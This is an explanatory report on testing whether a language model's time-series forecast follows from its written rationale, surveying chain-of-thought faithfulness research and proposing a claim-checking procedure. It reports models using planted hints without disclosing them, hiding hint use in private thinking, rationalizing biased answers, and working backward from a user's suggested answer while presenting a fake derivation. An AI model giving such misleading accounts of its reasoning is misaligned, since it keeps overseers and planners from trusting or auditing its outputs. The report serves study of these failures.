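# Whether a language model's time series forecast follows from the reasoning it states, and how to test it

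## What does it mean for a forecast to follow from the stated reasoning?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a town's hourly electricity demand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can forecast a series from a prompt that contains its past values. They can also write a rationale, which is text that gives reasons for the forecast. Nothing in the way these models work forces the forecast to match the rationale.

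Suppose a utility gives a model two weeks of hourly demand and asks for the next 24 hours. The model writes that demand will peak around 19:00, when people come home and cook, but the largest of its 24 numbers is at 12:00. A plot would show that the forecast contradicts the stated reasoning. If the largest number were at 19:00, the forecast would match the reasoning, but this would be only weak evidence that it followed from it. The model might have produced the same numbers after writing something else or nothing at all, and a plot cannot show whether it would have.

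### Forecasts, and how a language model writes one

The forecast values are the numbers for future time steps, and the number of steps is the horizon. In *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025) gave a reasoning model 96 past steps for most of their datasets and asked for the next 96. A point forecast has one number per step. A quantile forecast gives a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. In the example from the textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty*, the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10% quantile, and the 10% and 90% quantiles bound an 80% prediction interval. A rationale can concern the spread of the forecast as well as its centre. If the model writes that a storm makes Friday hard to predict, the interval for Friday should be wide.

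Language models read and write text, including numbers, in short pieces called tokens. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) got usable forecasts from general-purpose models by having them continue a string of digits. Their method, LLMTime, rescales the series, drops the decimal points and puts a comma between time steps. For GPT-3 it also puts a space between digits, because that model's tokenizer would otherwise split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and the open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits.

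The model gives each possible next token a probability, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a number with digits u₁ to uₙ this gives

p(u₁, …, uₙ) = p(u₁) × p(u₂ | u₁) × … × p(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

and every factor also depends on all the text that came earlier. In the demand example, the value for 12:00 comes after the sentence about the evening peak, but also after 336 hours of history and the twelve values for midnight to 11:00. Any of these can influence it. Nor does sampling digit by digit mean that the model settles the number digit by digit. How far its internal state already holds the full number before the first digit appears is the research question of *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026).

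Gruver and colleagues draw many samples, for instance 20, and take the median at each time step as the point forecast. If each sample came with its own rationale, the median forecast would still have none. Suppose a third of the samples have a narrow peak at 17:00, a third at 19:00 and a third at 21:00. Most samples are low at every hour, so the median forecast is flat, even though every rationale describes a peak.

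### The path around the text

The history can shape the forecast by two routes. It can lead the model to write a rationale, which then leads to the numbers. It can also lead to the numbers directly, because the past values are still in the prompt when the model starts on the forecast. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, write the process as a product of probabilities. With X for the history, Z for the reasoning and Y for the forecast, and leaving out the instruction and any outside knowledge, it comes to

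P(Y, Z | X) = P(Z | X) × P(Y | Z, X)

Here P(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes rationale Z after seeing history X, and P(Y | Z, X) is the probability that it then writes forecast Y. Because the second probability is conditioned on the history as well as the rationale, the model can forecast from the history alone. The formula still holds if the model writes a rationale but doesn't use it, in which case P(Y | Z, X) equals P(Y | X).

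Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sort the possibilities into four causal structures:

In a chain, the instruction affects the reasoning, and only the reasoning directly affects the answer. In a common cause structure, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning has no effect on the answer. In full connection, the instruction affects the reasoning, and both directly affect the answer. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

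A model that writes from left to right can behave in any of these ways, and its behaviour may vary between tasks. They describe the common-cause case as explaining rather than reasoning, meaning that the model writes text to fit an answer it was already likely to give. They add that this is hard to notice until the text and the answer contradict each other. The midday peak would be such a contradiction, but a mistake in converting the text into numbers would look the same.

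*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses terms from mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is how the answer changes when the input changes but the reasoning stays fixed. The indirect effect is how the answer changes because the input changed the reasoning. For a forecast, one could test the direct effect by changing the past values while keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect by keeping the past values while substituting reasoning that the model wrote for a different history.

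*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats the prompt's direct effect on the answer, which bypasses the chain of thought (the rationale a model writes before its answer), as a shortcut. One of the paper's conditions is that the prompt should add almost no information about the answer once the chain of thought is known: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information, P the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. This condition seems fair for a multiple-choice question but is probably too strict for a forecast. The rationale "Demand will peak at 19:00, a little above last week" leaves open the overnight level, the shape of the morning and the decimals of all 24 values, so the model has to get these from the history. It is more useful to test whether the features that the rationale does name reach the forecast through the text.

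### Agreement, dependence, disclosure and grounding

"Follows from" covers several properties, and a forecast can have any one of them without the rest.

A forecast agrees with its rationale when its values have the features the rationale describes. If the text puts the peak at 19:00, the largest value is at 19:00. Checking this takes only the text and the numbers. A forecast can agree with its rationale without depending on it. For example, the prompt might contain a grid operator's guess of an evening peak, which the model would copy into its numbers whatever rationale it wrote. The model might justify its 19:00 peak by falsely claiming that past days peaked then, without mentioning the operator.

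A forecast depends on the rationale if its values would have been different had the rationale been different. Jia and colleagues call the corresponding property necessity, and they point out that reading a transcript cannot reveal it, so one has to change the text and see how the answer changes. A forecast can depend on a rationale that it contradicts. For example, a model might falsely report that past peaks came at 19:00 and predict another at that hour, but then put the peak in row 19 of an hourly list that starts at 06:00, which is midnight. It might also lower all the values because of a factory closure that the rationale doesn't mention. The forecast would still depend on the rationale if writing 17:00 instead would have moved the peak to row 17, which is 22:00.

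Disclosure means that the rationale mentions the inputs that influenced the forecast. A rationale has only disclosure if it correctly cites the operator's note as an influence, but misdescribes the past data and predicts an evening peak when the forecast numbers peak at midday and would have done so whatever the rationale said. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused disclosure with dependence by counting a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. An unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the text. For example, the operator's note might lead the model to write "evening peak", and those words might then determine the numbers, even though the rationale never mentions the note.

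Grounding means that the rationale's claims about the past data are true. The opening case could be an example of grounding alone. Past days did peak at 19:00, as the model wrote, but the model may have copied its midday peak from a sample forecast elsewhere in the prompt, which it never mentions and would have copied regardless.

Faithfulness, the usual term in this literature, is the degree to which a rationale reflects what actually produced the output. This report divides it into dependence and disclosure. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead list four requirements. Causal relevance fails if negating a step can leave the answer unchanged. Causal dependence fails if the real reasons lie elsewhere, as in a post-hoc rationalization, which justifies an output settled by other means. Completeness is close to disclosure. Soundness requires the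 reasoning to be correct by the standards of its field. They say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then count all four requirements as jointly necessary.

### Convincing, and correct

A rationale can be persuasive without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They advise against using human ratings of explanation quality in faithfulness tests. People can rate whether an explanation sounds right, but they cannot judge whether it matches the model's process, because if they understood the process they would not need the explanation.

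Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Similarly, a forecaster that wrote fluent rationales for easy series and clumsy ones for hard series would help planners judge which forecasts to trust, even if the rationales had nothing to do with how it made them. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail, because every explanation simplifies and so will be unfaithful somewhere.

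Accuracy is separate again. A common measure is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE: the average size of the forecast's errors divided by the average error, over the history, of simply repeating the value from one season earlier. If the forecast misses by 30 megawatts on average and repeating yesterday's value misses by 40, the MASE is 0.75, and anything below 1 beats the simple method. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, a benchmark for forecasters that explain themselves, compute MASE against the real outcome, and have a model score from 1 to 5 how well the numbers fit the narrative. (They then combine the two to pick the best candidate, so a high rank there is not a measure of fit alone.)

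A forecast can do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other. A model might reason that tomorrow is a public holiday, so offices will close and the peak will move to midday, and then write numbers that follow this exactly. If it has the date of the holiday wrong, the rationale is faithful but the forecast is bad. In the opening case, the midday peak may turn out to be right even though it doesn't follow from the rationale.

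### Four ways to put text and numbers together

The order in which a system produces text and numbers limits what the text can do.

A model can explain its forecast after making it. LLMTime produces a forecast from digits alone, and Gruver and colleagues note that one can then question the model about its predictions. The forecast is already complete by then, so it cannot depend on the model's answer, but the answer may still accurately disclose what produced the forecast.

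The reasoning can come before the numbers, as a chain of thought. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a prompt for brief reasoning between two markers followed by a list of timestamps and values. Wang and colleagues also try a version that forecasts in rounds, with each part of the forecast added to the context for the next. When the reasoning comes first, the forecast can depend on it, but the model can still produce the numbers directly from the input series.

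Some developers teach models to reason about time series using rationales that another model wrote when it already knew the answer. *BrainCoT* (2026) describes such rationales as closer to post-hoc explanations. A model that learns from them will write its reasoning before its forecast, but in the style of an explanation written afterward.

A third arrangement passes the text to a separate forecaster, often a time series foundation model, a model pretrained on many series to forecast new ones, usually without reading or writing text. The direct path remains open, because the forecaster still receives the history. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model's reasoning ends in an instruction on when an event will act and on the direction, shape and relative size of its effect. The forecaster in this system receives a compressed version of the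 language model's internal activations rather than the words themselves, and these activations cover the series and the context as well as the reasoning.

Finally, the model can state parameters and leave the arithmetic to code. For a daily cycle the code might compute

y(t) = L + A × cos(2π(t − p) / 24)

where L is the average level, A the amplitude (half the distance between the top and bottom of the cycle), p the peak time and t the hour. With L = 500, A = 80 and p = 19, demand is 580 at 19:00, 420 at 07:00 and about 479 at 12:00. An evening peak in the parameters is an evening peak in the numbers, every time. The guarantee covers only the parameters, though. Why the model chose 80, and whether the sentence about cooking had anything to do with it, are as open as before.

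### Who needs to know

Suppose a planner at the utility reads in the model's reasoning that a heatwave will make demand peak in the evening, and schedules extra generation for 18:00. The weather service then withdraws its forecast of a heatwave, so the planner lowers the demand forecast by hand. This makes sense only if the model had raised its forecast because of the heatwave. If the model got its evening peak from last week's data, the planner has removed an effect that the forecast never included. Such adjustments are routine. *Choice under uncertainty* cites a survey of professional forecasters in which 55% either combined statistical forecasts with judgement or adjusted them by judgement.

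Reasons for uncertainty matter to a planner too. The same chapter describes a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. A missed sale costs $1.40 and a leftover bagel 10 cents, so the baker should make about 618. With a standard deviation of 40, the baker should make about 559. If a rationale attributes the wider spread to, say, a street festival, the festival accounts for about 59 extra bagels, provided it is what widened the spread.

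Disclosure matters most to an auditor, who examines the forecast later to find out why it failed or whether the model used information it should not have. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its written reasoning lists no obstacles, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. An auditor who only compares a forecast's text with its numbers could be misled in a similar way, because a model that used forbidden data can still write a rationale that matches its forecast at every hour.

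## What is known about whether language models' explanations reflect how they reach answers?

Most research on this question uses tasks where the answer is a letter, a yes or no, or a single number. The question matters beyond these tasks because many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, it was 17 of 27.

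### Planting a hint

The usual experiment measures whether a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Later studies followed the approach of *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and in others the position of the answers followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the features in their explanations.

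Turpin and colleagues never edited the reasoning. But as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, if the chains of thought are much the same with and without the biasing feature, and the answers differ, then something other than the reasoning must be changing the answers. That rules out what Bao and colleagues call a chain. An unmentioned hint could still change the wording of the reasoning, though, and the more it does, the weaker the argument is.

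Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes other cases, in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they saw none in the question.

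After Chen and colleagues tested two models, Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions from the same two exams. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong option that a text hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models.

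DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its score in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were blunter, which may have made them easier to mention. The model may also have changed between the two studies, and the judges applied different criteria.

### The count depends on the classifier

The criteria alone can move the result a long way. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, put the same 10,276 cases through three classifiers. A pattern search looked for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "the professor suggested". A combined method ran the same search and passed whatever it missed to a panel of three language models, which voted. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case separately. The pattern search found disclosure in 74.4% of cases, the combined method in 82.6% and Sonnet in 69.7%. (The 74.4% needs checking, because Young's own breakdown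 by type of hint works out at about 82% for the pattern search.)

| Hint | What it told the model | Disclosed, combined method | Disclosed, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this option as the key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
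| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | This option comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The combined method and Sonnet differed most on the professor hint. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the combined method counted the hint as disclosed and Sonnet didn't, while the reverse happened twice. If a chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the answer on scientific grounds, a pattern search counts the hint as disclosed. Sonnet was instructed to check whether the hint was "load-bearing", so it could reasonably classify the same hint as undisclosed.

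The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases, which sounds better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two methods' verdicts were independent. One method answers yes 97.3% of the time and the other 53.9%, so pₑ is 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 0.537. Kappa is then (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

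The models' rankings also changed with the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Young relied on agreement between classifiers instead of labelling cases by hand, so there is no way to tell which classifier was most accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava compared their own judge, a smaller open model, with hand labels. The judge agreed with the labels 80% of the time, but agreement was high because most chains of thought didn't mention the hint. Of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint, only 36% did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions.

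Even a perfect judge of this kind would read only the text, so it could not establish that the answer depends on the stated reasoning. In these studies, "load-bearing" means that the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer, which is still a form of disclosure.

### Hidden thinking and the visible answer

Many reasoning models write both an answer and their thinking, which the user may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The keywords appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, in the thinking alone in 55.4%, in the answer alone in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed 63% of the cases in which the keywords appeared.

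Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their thinking but not in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B's thinking contained hint keywords in 93.0% of cases, but none of its 819 answers did. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its thinking in 19.6% of cases.

There is a more ordinary explanation than the concealment the title suggests. The prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves little room to explain what influenced it. The thinking typically runs to thousands of tokens, and the keywords include common words like "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear there for unrelated reasons. Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also produce false matches, especially in the longer text.

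Which of the two texts a reader sees still matters, because a forecasting product may show only a short explanation beside the numbers.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models might explain their answers more faithfully without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary questions in reversed pairs. One pair asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts, and in the example they print, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible alone, but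 together they suggest that the model was leaning toward no before it had an argument.

They ran 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Sonnet's rate was slightly higher with a much larger budget. On some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it now made up reasons for a yes or a no.

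These rates are low. Earlier versions of the work reported higher ones (3.2% to 19.6%), which fell after better filtering removed ambiguous questions. Some of the remaining cases may be innocent, since reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that this explains every case. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument without changing its facts. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a model's internal activations, could also partly detect the model's leaning before the reasoning began.

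Arcuschin and colleagues also found that, on 215 hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached the right answer through a plainly illogical step written as if it were sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When asked about that step in a fresh conversation, the same model called it invalid. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

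In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edit prompts to find what causes a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, picks out unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, and an investigator model then tries 5 to 15 edits to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). With inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled the model, as the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them a and b.

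One approach counts an explanation as good if it helps somebody predict what an edit will do. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training. But a different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so there was no sign that a model had any access to its own workings that an outsider lacked. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words produced explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong.

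### How a model adds 36 and 59

The closest work to numerical forecasting concerns arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", each of which tends to activate for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features drive which others to diagram how the model gets from a prompt to its next token. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its behaviour changed as the diagram predicted.

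The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table, leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

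When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the diagram shows a different one. The researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add.

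The model gave its explanation after its answer, so the answer could not have depended on the explanation. If the prompt had asked for the steps first, the model might have written down the carried 1 and used it. The example is therefore strong evidence about explanations written after an answer, but much weaker evidence about chains of thought.

The addition features are also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at about minute 45, and in a table of monthly costs that rise by nearly equal amounts. It also helped to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted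 year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Continuing a table of numbers is very similar to forecasting a time series. If a model uses circuits like these to extend a series of hourly demand and then writes that it "extrapolated the weekly trend", that explanation may be as unrelated to its actual method as the explanation about carrying the 1 was.

The same study includes a chain of thought that works backwards from the user's answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. According to the diagram, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different answer, the model reasoned its way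 to that answer instead. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

A forecasting model could do something similar. Suppose last week's peak was 560 megawatts and the prompt contains an operator's guess of 580. The model might write that demand is growing by 20 megawatts a week and then forecast 580. The forecast would agree with the text and might even depend on the sentence about growth, but the model would have derived the growth rate from the guess. Only checking that rate against the history would reveal this.

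Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The addition result shows that a model can compute an answer one way and describe another, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or whether newer models do it.

### The case that reasoning is informative anyway

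Some researchers accept these results and still think the text is worth reading. Young reports that von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a model's thinking can be informative even when it is unfaithful on the surface. The argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing steps down. A model can easily use a planted hint without mentioning it, since it only has to copy a letter. But if it needs written intermediate results to finish a long calculation, those results have to be in the text. METR (2025) cites Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that chains of thought were more faithful when the model needed them to complete the task.

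*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by cutting that reasoning short. It argues that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can still be unfaithful, but in fewer ways. Arcuschin and colleagues summarise nostalgebraist's view that other methods of explaining models have similar trouble with faithfulness and can express less than chain-of-thought reasoning.

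Zaman and Srivastava attack the planted-hint test itself. They first reproduced the usual result: in three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind a switched answer left out the hint. They then asked whether the hint had worked through the text all the same. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the plain question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the original reasoning, and cₕ the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint. The two effects, averaged over questions, are

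direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the model is given no hint, only reasoning that it wrote under the hint's influence and that never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for gemma-3-4b. When the hint was in metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

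This is good evidence that a hint can affect the answer through the stated reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, and it undercuts the assumption that the reasoning stays the same with and without a biasing feature. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer, because a planner who reads such a rationale still doesn't learn about the hint.

They also argue that omissions may reflect compression. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated how often at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, the figure was close to 0.9 at k = 16, although it stayed nearly flat for the subtler hints. This figure can be high even when few individual responses mention the hint. If every response had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89.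 Someone who asks for one forecast gets one rationale, so the relevant figure for them is the rate per response.

### What carries over to forecasting

A planted hint either changes a multiple-choice answer or doesn't, but a note can change a forecast by any amount. For example, a note about a heatwave might raise the 18:00 value by 3% and leave the other hours alone. Because samples vary anyway, detecting the effect takes many forecasts with the note and many without it. The stated rationale can also be partly accurate. If it attributes a 10% rise to the heatwave, it mentions the right input but misstates the size of the effect, and a classifier that looks for mentions would pass it.

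The planted hints were also misleading, whereas most of what influences a forecast is legitimate and useful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If forecasting is similar, rationales will often omit ordinary inputs such as last Tuesday's curve. One model on 445 puzzles is thin evidence, but it suggests that acknowledgment rates measured with misleading hints could overstate how often models disclose what influences their forecasts.

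A forecast also has no single correct derivation. Arcuschin and colleagues could catch contradictions because each of their questions had one right answer, and they expect detection to be harder where several arguments are valid. Demand might peak at 19:00 because people cook then, because it gets dark, or because it peaked then last week. These can all be true at once, so a model can give whichever reason fits its forecast.

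The same difficulty affects more formal measures. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which the answer can be derived, and treat any further dependence on the other steps as unfaithful. In symbols, the part that concerns the answer is

I(Y; A \ σ(Y) | q, σ(Y))

where Y is the answer, q the question, A all the reasoning steps and σ(Y) the supporting ones. For a mathematics problem σ(Y) usually exists. For a forecast it usually doesn't, because no set of sentences about cooking and daylight yields 24 values to the nearest megawatt.

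On mathematics and multi-step questions, Liu and colleagues found more of this unfaithfulness when the model was less certain of its answer. The link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. The first finding is worrying for forecasts, which are almost always uncertain, although uncertainty about a calculation differs from uncertainty about a future event. The second is easier to apply to forecasting, and it implies that a model's record of accuracy would be little reason to trust its rationales.

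METR's argument is weakest for routine forecasts. LLMTime gets usable forecasts from digits alone, so a model can continue a regular series without writing any steps. The argument should apply better when the model can't read the forecast directly from the history, such as when it has to move last year's holiday pattern to a new date and subtract the load of a closed factory. Even then, the dip during factory hours might come from the written calculation while the overnight level comes straight from the history, and a single faithfulness score would average the two.

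Explanations of forecasts are in one respect easier to test than explanations of exam answers. A chain of thought for a multiple-choice question generally ends by naming the letter, so finding the same letter in the answer is little evidence that the model reached it through the stated reasoning. A rationale for a forecast of 24 values may specify the trend, amplitude and peak time without listing any of the values. Each of these can be checked separately against the forecast, without access to the model's internals.

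## How can a stated trend, amplitude or peak time be checked against the forecast values?

A short calculation can check a statement such as "demand will peak near 19:00" by finding whether the largest of the 24 forecast values falls near that time. This tests whether the forecast agrees with the stated reasoning, but testing whether it depends on that reasoning usually requires editing the reasoning text.

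The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the rationale into single claims.
2. Write each claim as a feature, a time window and an expected value.
3. Measure the feature in the forecast values.
4. Compare the measurement with the expected value, within a tolerance chosen beforehand.
5. Report the share of checkable claims that pass, and the share of claims that were checkable at all.

### Splitting the rationale into claims

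Suppose the utility's model forecasts 24 hourly values, from midnight to 23:00, and writes: "Demand has grown all week. Tomorrow it should peak near 19:00, at around 580 megawatts, because people will be home cooking. It will drop quickly overnight, and a storm could push the peak higher."

| Words | Feature | Window | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand has grown all week | None in the forecast | Past week | – |
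| Peak near 19:00 | Time of the highest value | All 24 hours | 19:00 |
| Around 580 megawatts | Highest value | All 24 hours | 580 |
| People will be home cooking | None | – | – |
| Drop quickly overnight | Change per hour | Unclear | A large fall |
| A storm could push the peak higher | Upper quantile | Around 19:00 | Well above the median |

The sentence about the past week concerns grounding, so it needs a separate check against the history. The clause about cooking gives a cause, which hourly values can't contradict. The storm clause is about the spread of the forecast, so it can be checked if the model gave quantiles but not if it gave one number per hour.

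"Overnight" is ambiguous because the 24 values include the end of one night and the start of the next. Clements and Reade (2020), in *Forecasting and forecast narratives*, had a similar problem with the Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Reports, where the period the text refers to is often unclear even though the date of each report is known.

People, rules or a language model can do the splitting, but they should not see the forecast. Otherwise, they may interpret "overnight" as whichever hours show a fall.

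If a rationale makes n claims about the forecast, of which k are checkable and m pass, then

coverage = k / n

pass rate = m / k

The rationale above makes five claims about tomorrow. Only two of them, the time and height of the peak, can be checked as stated against a point forecast, so coverage is 40%.

A pass rate reported without the coverage can mislead, because a model can avoid failing by making few checkable statements. In *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models rate flood damage from Hurricane Harvey as low, medium or high in 500-metre grid squares of Harris County, Texas, and give a rationale for each rating. One of the study's scores is the share of a rationale's directional statements, such as that a square lies low, that fit the data and the researchers' assumptions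 about what raises the risk. A rationale with no such statements scores 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.47, and any rationales that scored 1 by default would have raised those averages. When there are no checkable statements (k = 0), the pass rate is better left undefined.

Another of their scores compares the damage level stated in the rationale with the model's final label. A rule-based parser looks for the rationale's concluding statement of the level, then for set phrases such as "severity resolves to". If it finds no clear level, the rationale counts as a mismatch. On 4,614 test squares, five of the models matched more than 99.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 88.0% and Qwen3-30B 82.1%. Because the score combines contradictions with rationales the parser couldn't read, it doesn't show which of them lowered those two models' scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that a later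 step, which lowers some labels by one level, may also have left rationales out of date. But that step changed only 5.1% of DeepSeek-R1's labels and 4.2% of Qwen's, so it can explain less than half of either model's mismatches.

The scores near 100% are less impressive because the model only has to repeat a label. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, found similarly few contradictions in multiple-choice questions about time series. Their judge model flagged a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer in 1% to 2% of cases.

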